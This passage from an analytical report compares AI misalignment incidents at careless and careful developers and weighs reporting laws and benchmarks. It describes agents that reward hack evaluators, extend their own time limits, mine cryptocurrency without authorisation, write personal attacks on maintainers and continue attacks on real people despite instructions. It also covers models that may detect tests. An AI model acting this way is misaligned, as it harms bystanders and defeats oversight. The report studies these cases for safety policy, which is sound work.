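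A later Grok scandal drew a firmer response. In late 2025, users found that tagging Grok under photographs of real women and children would make it produce sexualised versions. *Grok Is a Straight Shooter* (Anirban, 2026) recounts that the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January 2026, the attorney general of California followed within days, and the European Commission began formal proceedings on 26 January. X restricted image editing to paying subscribers and said it would block certain edits where local law forbids them. In March, three teenagers sued xAI. Grok did what its users wanted, so this was a case of misuse, made easy by missing safeguards. Regulators probably moved faster because the law already covered such images, whereas hateful speech is generally legal in the United States.

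### How careful was xAI, and how careful is it now?

The main evidence against xAI in July 2025 is that it released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests and their results. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified* quotes safety researchers at two rival companies who objected. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" and said that other major developers at least tested their models before release and wrote down what they found. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, denied that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Without a published report, outsiders could not check either claim.

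80,000 Hours found that xAI had never published any safety research and appeared to have two dedicated safety researchers, whereas other companies had whole teams. AI Lab Watch, an independent monitoring project, gave xAI the lowest safety score of any frontier developer. Musk's posts suggest that xAI released Grok 4 within about a week of its final training run, which left little time for testing. xAI published a safety report in August, when the public had already been using the model for weeks. The report included tests with outside evaluators such as the UK government, which indicated that Grok 4 could pose serious risks without proper safeguards, including help with biological weapons.

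Other ratings were less clear-cut. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index in which experts grade AI companies on safety. In the edition that Fortune (2025) reported on in December, five months after the Hitler posts, xAI ranked fourth of eight, ahead of Meta and three Chinese developers, though it was still among the companies graded D.

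The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, dropped xAI to seventh of nine developers with an F. It scored 0.65 on a scale where a D is worth 1. DeepSeek and Mistral, which ranked below it, also received Fs. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company had published a fuller safety framework, but they found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

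The index relies on public documents and a survey, and xAI was among the companies that did not return the survey. A company that tests its models thoroughly in secret could therefore get about the same grade as one that hardly tests them. This is a smaller problem here because this report counts poor disclosure as carelessness, but it makes the F weak evidence about what xAI does internally. A lawsuit from June 2026 might reveal more. In it, a former engineer alleges that xAI fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety, according to iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026).

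By October 2026 the company was calling itself SpaceXSI, as its *Terms of Service* (2026) show. The newest evidence on its models comes from tests rather than an incident. The safety start-up Gray Swan has launched a tracker that measures, among other things, reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Grok 4.7 did this 50.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for two of Anthropic's models.

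Those figures suggest that a developer can largely train this behaviour away and that xAI had not done so. But Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok, at 62.8 percent, although the company came third in the 2026 index. A company's reputation for care is therefore an unreliable guide to how any one of its models behaves.

### Sakana AI's self-scoring systems

Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, had two smaller failures with systems it built on other companies' language models. In August 2024 it introduced the AI Scientist, a program that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its builders, Chris Lu and colleagues, reported in *The AI Scientist* (2024) that when an experiment ran over its time limit, the program sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run its code kept relaunching itself until a person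 intervened.

The developers noticed this and described it in the paper. They had put few barriers between the program and the computer it ran on, and they advised users to isolate it strictly. The runaway code looks like an ordinary programming error and is best explained by missing safeguards. Changing the time limit is closer to misalignment, because the program removed a restriction its developers had meant it to obey.

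In February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites code to run faster on graphics chips, and claimed that it made some operations 10 to 100 times faster. Users on X tried the code and found that some of these gains were false. An OpenAI researcher reported that one piece of code, supposedly 150 times faster, was three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation program that sometimes let it avoid the check for correct answers. The company apologised, closed many of the loopholes and began revising its paper. Later that year it published a tougher benchmark for such systems.

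This was reward hacking, and it is a clearer example of misalignment than anything Grok did in 2025. Sakana repeatedly selected whichever code scored best, so the system could exploit any flaw in the scoring. Only six months earlier, Sakana had reported a program tampering with its own limits, and some of the same researchers worked on both projects. Even so, outsiders had to tell the company that its results were wrong. If a small company can miss the implications of its own earlier failure, other companies may find it even harder to learn from that failure.

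The harm was slight in both cases. The AI Scientist wasted some computing resources, and the second system misled readers for a short time.

### ROME's unrequested activity

The ROME case is more worrying, although as far as is known it did little damage. Researchers affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used reinforcement learning to train ROME, an AI agent, to carry out software tasks. Their paper *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the agent opened an unauthorised connection from their servers to an outside computer and used some of their processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

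Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic. The researchers at first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder or a misconfigured network. When the alerts continued, they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with the agent's actions. They concluded that the behaviour was a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely, and that current models still badly lacked safety and control. They then added safety examples to the agent's training.

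On the researchers' account, this is misalignment combined with weak containment. Their comparison of records is good evidence that the agent's actions produced the traffic, but it doesn't show why the agent took those actions. Mining cryptocurrency would not have earned the agent a reward on a software task. The agent may have been pursuing resources because they are generally useful, or it may have reproduced something from its training data while trying out commands, which would be much less alarming. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because they have only a short account from the team.

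### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used graph-drawing program maintained by volunteers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, rejected it because the project required a human to take responsibility for contributions. In response, the agent researched him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and speculated about his insecurities. Shambaugh described this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

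He was the target and also raised the alarm, because the agent's owner was barely supervising it. The agent later posted an apology. Its owner eventually came forward anonymously, described the project as a social experiment and denied having ordered the attack. The owner also published the agent's personality file, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. The agent had already broken Matplotlib's existing rule, so Matplotlib did not need a new one.

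Bad instructions and missing supervision seem to explain most of this. The owner told the agent to stand its ground but denies telling it to attack anyone, though nobody outside can fully verify that. If the denial is true, there was some misalignment too, because the language model wrote a personal attack on a stranger without being asked. In that case, the owner's carelessness doesn't explain everything, and the model's developer also has something to learn.

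### Few small teams train powerful models

None of these incidents involves a small independent team that trained a highly capable model from scratch. xAI is a large laboratory with one of the world's biggest supercomputers. Sakana and the agent's owner used models that others had trained. The ROME researchers trained their own agent, but they started from an existing model of moderate size and were backed by one of China's largest technology companies.

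Few obscure teams have a powerful model of their own at present, because training a frontier model costs too much. Some of these teams may also have had failures that nobody reported. The existing cases are therefore better evidence about large laboratories with weak safety practices, and about people who build on others' models, than about the obscure teams often imagined in the argument that careless developers will fail first. They offer little guidance on what would happen if cheaper training put powerful models in many more hands.

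| Case | Developer | Best explanation | Who noticed first | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Large laboratory | Bad instructions | Users | xAI reversed the instruction |
| Grok, May 2025 | Large laboratory | Bad instructions | Users | xAI published its prompts and promised reviews |
| Grok, July 2025 | Large laboratory | Bad instructions, missing safeguards and some misalignment | Users | xAI removed old code; a Turkish court blocked some posts |
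| AI Scientist, 2024 | Start-up using others' models | Missing safeguards and some misalignment | Its developers | Sakana advised strict isolation |
| AI CUDA Engineer, 2025 | Start-up using others' models | Misalignment (reward hacking) | Users | Sakana fixed its tests and later released a tougher benchmark |
| ROME, reported in 2025 | Research team at a large company | Misalignment and weak containment | Alibaba's firewall | The team added safety training |
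| Software maintainer, 2026 | Individual using others' models | Bad instructions and missing supervision | The target | The owner came forward |

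## Would such incidents be noticed and reported?

Outsiders spotted five of the seven failures in that table because the evidence was public. When a system misbehaves during training or inside a company's own network, the public learns of it only if the developer notices and decides to report it.

### From an event to the public record

To notice an incident, the developer first needs a record of what the system did, such as the commands an agent ran and the computers it contacted. Software often logs errors, but an agent that successfully does something it shouldn't may produce no error. A small team may also delete its logs quickly to save on storage.

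Agents can produce far more text than a person could check, so a developer that takes this seriously needs automated monitoring of its records and staff to follow up the alerts. Even large companies publish little about how they do this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) found no public control plan for at least three companies. Such a plan sets out how a company would keep a model in check even if the model tried to undermine the company's control. Another company told reviewers it had emergency measures and internal monitoring, but it had disclosed no formal plan. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

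Developers also have to recognise an incident as misalignment. ROME's developers at first mistook its activity for an ordinary security problem. A team with nobody thinking about misalignment could have blocked the connection and investigated no further. It would then have missed the misalignment, even though it hid nothing.

Finally, the developer needs a reason to disclose the incident. Disclosure mostly benefits other developers and the public, while the company that discloses risks lawsuits and lost customers. A research group may disclose a failure because it is an interesting result, and a company known for its safety work may gain some credit for candour, but a start-up looking for its next investor has neither reason.

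These losses multiply. The chances below are invented, but they show how lopsided the public record could become.

| Step | Careful developer | Developer without a safety team |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps a usable log | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Someone reads the log | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The reader recognises misalignment | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The developer tells the public | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All four | 0.27 | 0.006 |

If careless developers had 100 private failures and careful ones had 10, the public would hear, on average, of fewer than one from the careless developers and between two and three from the careful ones. Careful developers would then account for 82 percent of the known failures but only 9 percent of all failures.

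A list of disclosed incidents is a poor guide to which developers are careless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* analyses several cases from the summer of 2026 in which frontier models got around their restrictions and acted on real systems. The reports came from Hugging Face and OpenAI, from Anthropic, and from the UK's AI Security Institute. Less careful developers may have had no such failures that summer, or may not have looked for them.

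### What users post on X

If a developer doesn't disclose incidents, outsiders can collect what its users say in public. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did this with posts on X for *Scheming in the wild*, a project funded by the AI Security Institute. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

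Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, they collected 3,391,950 posts. Each post contained an AI term, a word that suggested misbehaviour or alarm (such as "sabotage" or "yikes"), and either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, removed the plainly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read those posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that the evidence was clear and a mundane explanation was less plausible, though the evidence might be partial or the behaviour minor.

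Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event and excluding experiments left 698 incidents. One incident, in which an agent cleared hundreds of emails from a user's inbox while the user told it to stop, accounted for 112 posts.

The 183,420 items that the paper's abstract calls transcripts are posts that passed a deliberately loose filter, and only about one in 200 passed the next stage. Most of the 698 incidents were fairly weak cases, since 516 scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more. The highest score, an 8, went to the attack on the Matplotlib maintainer.

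Most of the harm was slight or easy to reverse, but one coding agent destroyed a system that held two and a half years of students' work. In another case, a user asked an agent to start another company's model. The agent failed, then pretended to be that model for seven hours. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that incompetence may explain the more harmful cases better than scheming does. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its user or had a different goal.

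The number of incidents found rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days of the study to 319 in the last 32. Posts that passed the loose filter rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in talk about AI does not explain the rise. But during those months companies also released models that were better at working alone, and OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, came out in November. People may have had more failures to post because they had handed more work to agents. Telling whether the systems had become more inclined to misbehave would require knowing how often they had behaved well.

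The study gives no count by developer, although the scoring model had to record which company and model each post mentioned. A ranking from these data would mean little anyway, because a popular product has more users to complain about it. Most of the paper's examples involve well-known models such as Claude, Gemini and Grok. A start-up with forty customers might have none who post on X, so the study could miss its incidents.

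The scoring model is another weak point. The researchers tested it on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. Its agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.70 between the two experts. But the researchers picked those 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they had identified, whereas good evidence was very rare in the full set. A test on 52 posts can't rule out that the model wrongly passed one post in 400, which would have produced over 450 false cases, or about half of the 895.

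Other errors would make the count too low. Many users never post about what happens to them, and people who see incidents at work may have to keep them confidential. People also can't report a deception until they discover it. For example, Grok claimed for months that a human team was reviewing the edits users submitted to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, when no such process existed.

The method's great advantage for early warning is that it needs no help from the developer. It can pick up failures at a company that keeps no logs, as long as some of its users are watching. But it misses failures during training or in a company's internal systems unless an employee posts about them.

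### The Observatory's later counts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now monitors these posts continuously through its Loss of Control Observatory. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the Observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 in the year so far. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives similar rounded figures and reports that software developers posted most of the year's cases. In one milder case, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to get its user a place. It later apologised but could not restore the stranger's position.

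The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) presents July as a record, but the earlier study found almost the same daily rate, with 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. If the 1,664 cases run to the end of July, the monthly average was about 238, so July was 29 percent above average and June was unusually low. Unless the Observatory changed its methods in the meantime, much of the near-doubling from June to July is due to the low June count.

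Other public records include fewer of these cases. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026), less than half of the Observatory's count for July alone. Such databases draw heavily on news reports, which rarely cover cases like a coding agent lying about a test. In an extreme example, the OECD's monitor covers all of July's 300 or so incidents in a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

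METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a stricter definition and counts even fewer incidents. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and tried to conceal something. Nobody can infer the true number of failures from these counts, because each depends on where its compilers looked and what they chose to include.

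### What developers have to report by law

A law can oblige a developer to report failures that its users cannot see. California enacted one, SB 53, in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which are those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. (An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the total measures the computing power that went into training.)

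A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The National Law Review describes these duties as already binding.

An incident has to be grave to count. SB 53 lists four kinds:

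- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

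Only the fourth kind of incident can include a near miss, and it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. Grok's antisemitic posts, Sakana's false speed gains and the attack on the Matplotlib maintainer would almost certainly fall outside all four kinds, whatever the size of the model. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that never looks for incidents may never have to report one.

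The duties vary with the developer's revenue as well as its computing power.

| Under SB 53 | Frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue | Other frontier developer | Developer with no model above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million | None set | None |
| Must publish a safety framework | Yes | No | No |
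| Must publish a report when releasing a frontier model | Yes, including its risk assessments | Yes, but only basic facts | No |
| Must not retaliate against risk staff who speak up | Yes | Yes | No |

A frontier developer with lower revenue must therefore report, but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't. The required documents can also contain little detail. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for them and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

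Even when a developer reports an incident to the state, other developers may learn little about it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Other developers might learn from it that a model had deceived its developer, but not what kind of training led to the deception.

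The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's reporting threshold, and requires developers of such models to report serious incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the Act's deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, and note that an emergency response may need information within hours or minutes.

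### How a capability slips below the threshold

Both thresholds measure computing power, which is only a stand-in for what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers need less of it to reach the same capability. Suppose a certain capability takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls threefold every year. After t years it takes

10^26 / 3^t operations

If the requirement falls threefold every year, it reaches 10^24 when 3^t = 100, which takes about 4.2 years. If it falls sixfold every year, this takes 2.6 years. A model with this capability can fall below the Californian threshold almost at once, and below the European one after 2.1 years at the slower rate or 1.3 years at the faster.

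Suppose a small company trains a model with 10^24 operations and has never trained a larger one. SB 53 does not require it to report incidents, whether within 15 days or 24 hours, or to publish anything when it releases the model. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not apply to it either. But the model is as capable as one that fell under all these rules four years earlier.

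SB 53 similarly encourages but does not require frontier developers, including large ones, to report incidents involving their models below the threshold.

Teams that fine-tune an open-weight model probably fall outside the law too. The computing power threshold counts both a model's original training and later fine-tuning, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power. On the most natural reading, a team that downloads a large model and uses little computing power to adapt it would not qualify. A team that only connects someone else's model to its product, without any training, clearly would not qualify.

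California's Department of Technology must review these definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but the reviews are meant to keep SB 53's definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier. If the leading developers use increasing amounts of computing power, that would be a reason to raise the threshold, which would exempt more of the developers behind them.

### Should small developers be exempt?

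California left small companies out of SB 53 on purpose. The law's findings state the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also say that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

There are good reasons for an exemption. A safety framework and regular risk assessments take up a much larger share of a ten-person company's budget than of a large laboratory's. By the time a capability is cheap, society has also had some years to prepare for it, and stronger systems may be available for defence. A threshold based on computing power is also practical because a developer can estimate before training whether the law will apply. Capability is much harder to measure, and a developer might not know it until the model is finished.

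Serious reports could also get lost among many trivial ones. The 698 incidents on X came from over three million posts, more than a government office with a small staff could sort through.

These arguments are strong against giving small companies all the paperwork of large ones, but weaker against requiring them to report serious incidents they discover, because a company with no such incidents has nothing to report. This duty could depend on the harm an incident caused or nearly caused, whatever the size of the model. A company that doesn't monitor its systems would still miss many incidents, but it couldn't legally keep quiet about the ones it found.

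### Reaching the incidents that the law misses

According to The News International, the Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents. A voluntary commitment would do little about careless companies, because the companies most likely to agree are those that already look for problems.

Confidential reporting would make it less risky to report incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report their reactions to medicines. Individual reports may be wrong, but many together can reveal a pattern. A similar scheme for AI could take reports from small developers, their customers and the public, and could include near misses. SB 53 already keeps reports confidential and gives the public a way to submit them, so California would mainly need to widen the range of incidents it covers.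 To help other developers, whoever ran the scheme would also have to publish the technical cause of each failure without naming the company.

Duties could also fall on the companies that supply computing power or models. A cloud provider could tell a customer about suspicious traffic, as happened with ROME, and report serious cases to a regulator. But it would usually see only the traffic, in which an AI agent mining cryptocurrency looks much like a human intruder doing the same. Closer monitoring would intrude on customers' privacy and miss any model that runs on its owner's hardware.

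A company that supplies a model over the internet is better placed to detect incidents, because it can often see the instructions a customer gave and what the model did in response. It may also notice the same failure at dozens of small customers who each think it is their own bug. But it has a reason not to report what it finds, since a report might damage its model's reputation.

Employees can report incidents that their company would rather keep quiet, if the law protects them. SB 53's new protection covers only employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may cover nobody at a company with no safety staff. Other employees keep their existing right to report violations of the law, but that right is of little use if the company had no duty to report the incident. Protecting every worker at every developer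 would close this gap with little burden on companies that don't retaliate, though a worker would still have to notice the problem.

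## What can others learn from a careless developer's failure?

When a careless developer's failure becomes public, other developers have to decide whether the same thing could happen to them, which depends on its cause. The cause may lie in methods most developers use, such as a common way of training agents, or in the developer's own mistake, such as a badly worded instruction or a missing safeguard. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on old instructions it had given Grok. If those instructions were the whole cause, a rival with better ones had little to learn from the incident.

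### How much one incident should change minds

Take two hypotheses about some type of failure. Under the first, common training methods tend to produce it. Under the second they don't, and it happens only when a developer makes a mistake of its own. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the first hypothesis after an incident:

P(shared | incident) = P(incident | shared) × P(shared) / [P(incident | shared) × P(shared) + P(incident | local) × P(local)]

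Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared cause and a local cause start out equally likely. A careless developer has such an incident with probability 0.9 if the cause is shared and 0.8 if it is local, because it makes so many mistakes that it would probably fail either way. Its incident raises the probability of a shared cause only from 0.5 to 0.53. A careful developer has such an incident with probability 0.5 if the cause is shared, but only 0.05 if it is local, because it rarely makes the necessary mistake. Its incident raises the probability of a shared cause from 0.5 to 0.91.

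By these numbers, it would take the same failure at about 20 careless developers to provide as much evidence as one at a careful developer, even if the careless developers' mistakes were unrelated. It is therefore reasonable to discount careless developers' failures somewhat, as an impartial engineer would. But the discount still leaves that engineer at roughly even odds, which is reason to investigate further, and the same invented numbers show how much a follow-up could add.

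| Evidence (invented numbers) | Probability if the cause is shared | Probability if it is local | Resulting chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident at a careless developer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Incident at a careful developer | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Careless developer's incident, which recurs after investigators remove the suspected mistake | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Careless developer's incident, then the same failure in a careful developer's model | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.05 | 0.92 |
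| Careless developer's incident, then no such failure in a careful developer's model | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.95 | 0.37 |

Almost all the information from an incident comes from the investigation that follows, so a careless developer's incident can be as informative as a careful developer's, provided someone can investigate it.

### What investigators need

Real failures often have several causes. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from aviation accident investigation and treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. The chain begins with system factors, which come from how the developer built the agent (its training data, learning methods and standing instructions, for example), and contextual factors, which come from the task, tools and information. These lead to what Ezell and colleagues call cognitive errors, such as overlooking a warning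 or choosing a bad plan, though they don't assume that agents have human-like minds.

The system factors behind a failure can be specific to one developer or shared with others. Ezell and colleagues' examples include the May 2025 change to Grok's prompt, which was specific to xAI, but a learning method may be common to the whole industry. Developers can't always tell which factor mattered. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem.

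Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that investigators need. Activity logs record the agent's instructions, any written reasoning, and everything it read and did. System documentation covers the exact version of the model and recent changes to it. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the model to rerun the incident. The third kind is information about which tools the agent had and what those tools returned.

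Without such details, different failures can look the same. Ezell and colleagues mention two crashes involving the same model of self-driving vehicle. Another vehicle's unexpected braking triggered one crash, and in the other the system misidentified a stop sign. In a database that recorded only the vehicle and the injuries, these would look like the same problem. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain an agent's logs or reasoning.

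A careless developer is the least likely to have kept this evidence. Its model supplier may have some of it, but not for long. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years when it detected a policy violation, and not at all for some approved customers. However, small developers' systems are often easy for others to rebuild. Anyone can rerun an open-weight model if they have the right version and the logs. The owner of the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer published the agent's personality file, so researchers could give the same file to several companies' models and see which ones write a personal attack.

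### The Mythos 5 investigation

The fullest public example of such an inquiry concerns a model from a more careful developer. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer who was not involved in the exercise. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as simulated. This suggested a fairly comforting explanation specific to that setup, that the evaluators had left the exercise connected to the internet and the model had made an honest mistake.

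In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by changing what the model knew. In long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They then let the model continue while another program generated plausible results for its commands, so that nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of added information. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

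With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A lack of information therefore cannot explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in something like motivated reasoning. For instance, it often treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was not human, although many human programmers keep such files.

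They then replayed the incident with six other models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Five of the six frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people. This result depended partly on the question's wording. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

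In a broader test of 100 simulated scenarios, six of eight models sometimes attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the other four in between 0.3 and 8 percent. This is strong evidence that the problem was not limited to Anthropic, although two developers are a small sample. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks and so favours reasoning that lets them continue, but they could not confirm this without detailed information about how the companies trained the models.

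The lower scores are hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never attempted the final step, but it mostly cited practical obstacles. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, so they may have improved or may have become better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra correctly concluded in 89 percent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated.

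The inquiry required unredacted records, the models' full reasoning, Anthropic's cooperation and thousands of simulated runs. A small company with a similar failure would probably have none of these unless a government institute or its model supplier helped.

Even a developer with all the evidence can get the cause wrong. Anthropic investigated several incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September, after editing and replaying the records, it withdrew that explanation and blamed recklessness and biased reasoning. It then searched its training data and found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 3 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, but these did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic found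 no definitive root cause. If a company with complete records took two months to correct its first account, a careless developer's explanation from the first week should not be given much weight.

### Do careful developers' models do better on the same test?

Researchers can also look for shared causes without waiting for an incident, by testing many developers' models in the same situation. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five developers this way. It builds on an earlier test by Aengus Lynch and others. That test had only three scenarios, which Zhang and colleagues considered contrived. *AM-Bench* adapts a theory from criminology that people commit fraud when they are under pressure, have an opportunity and can justify it to themselves.

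In each of 35 scenarios, an agent has an office job with an inbox, some tools and two or three simple tasks. While doing them, it comes across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and a harmful way to respond to it. Nobody points out either one. The scenarios combine five kinds of threat with seven industries, and each model went through every scenario 25 times, or 875 runs per model. Another AI model judged the results and agreed fairly well with a human expert on a sample of 105.

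The researchers also removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each developer's strongest tested model misbehaved, next to that developer's score in the 2026 AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores.

| Model | Developer's index score | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Threat only | Neither |
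|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 2.66 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2.28 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 2.01 | 62.1 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 0.65 | 36.3 | 31.2 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | F | 33.1 | 18.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

The two companies with the best scores for care had the best results, but the third-ranked company had the worst. The rank correlation between care and good behaviour is 0.6, and with only five developers, a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in six. DeepSeek-R1 is also much older than the other models, so its result is harder to compare.

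Models from the same company also differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7 percent of runs, and its successor in 0.2 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in 12.5 percent, and the smallest model in the same family in 18.5 percent. Small businesses often choose the cheapest version, so a careful developer's reputation may be based on a model those businesses don't use.

Grok and Gemini misbehaved in the same scenarios but responded differently when one suspected cause was removed at a time. Removing the opportunity cut Grok's rate of misbehavior from 36 percent to under 10 percent, but Gemini's was still 35 percent. Removing only the threat made little difference to Grok's rate and nearly halved Gemini's. If Grok had failed like this at a customer's office and xAI had told everyone to close off the opportunity, Google would have solved less than half of its own problem by following that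 advice.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested agents under pressure to meet performance targets. Grok 4.20 misbehaved most often, in 62.8 percent of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for second at 43.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 never misbehaved, though the sample was small enough that its true failure rate could be nearly 9 percent. That model also attacked a real company in one of the incidents Anthropic investigated, so a perfect score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

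*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found hardly any difference in misconduct between families of models when agents traded and emailed one another in a simulated market. The standard deviation of misconduct rates was about 10 percentage points among versions within a family, but only about 2 points between family averages. Some of the variation within families must be noise, because one model sent only 21 emails. If the true rate were 30 percent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 10 points in a sample that size. Even so, these results don't support judging a model by its developer.

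Careful developers' models therefore do better in some cases, but not in general. Anthropic's models did very well in two of these three studies. A careful developer that hears of a rival's failure can run the same situation on its own models instead of comparing reputations. This can show whether its models fail in the same way, which is what it most needs to know, even if the cause of the original failure stays in dispute. The result is reliable only if the models don't behave differently because they recognise the test.

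### Engineers and alchemists

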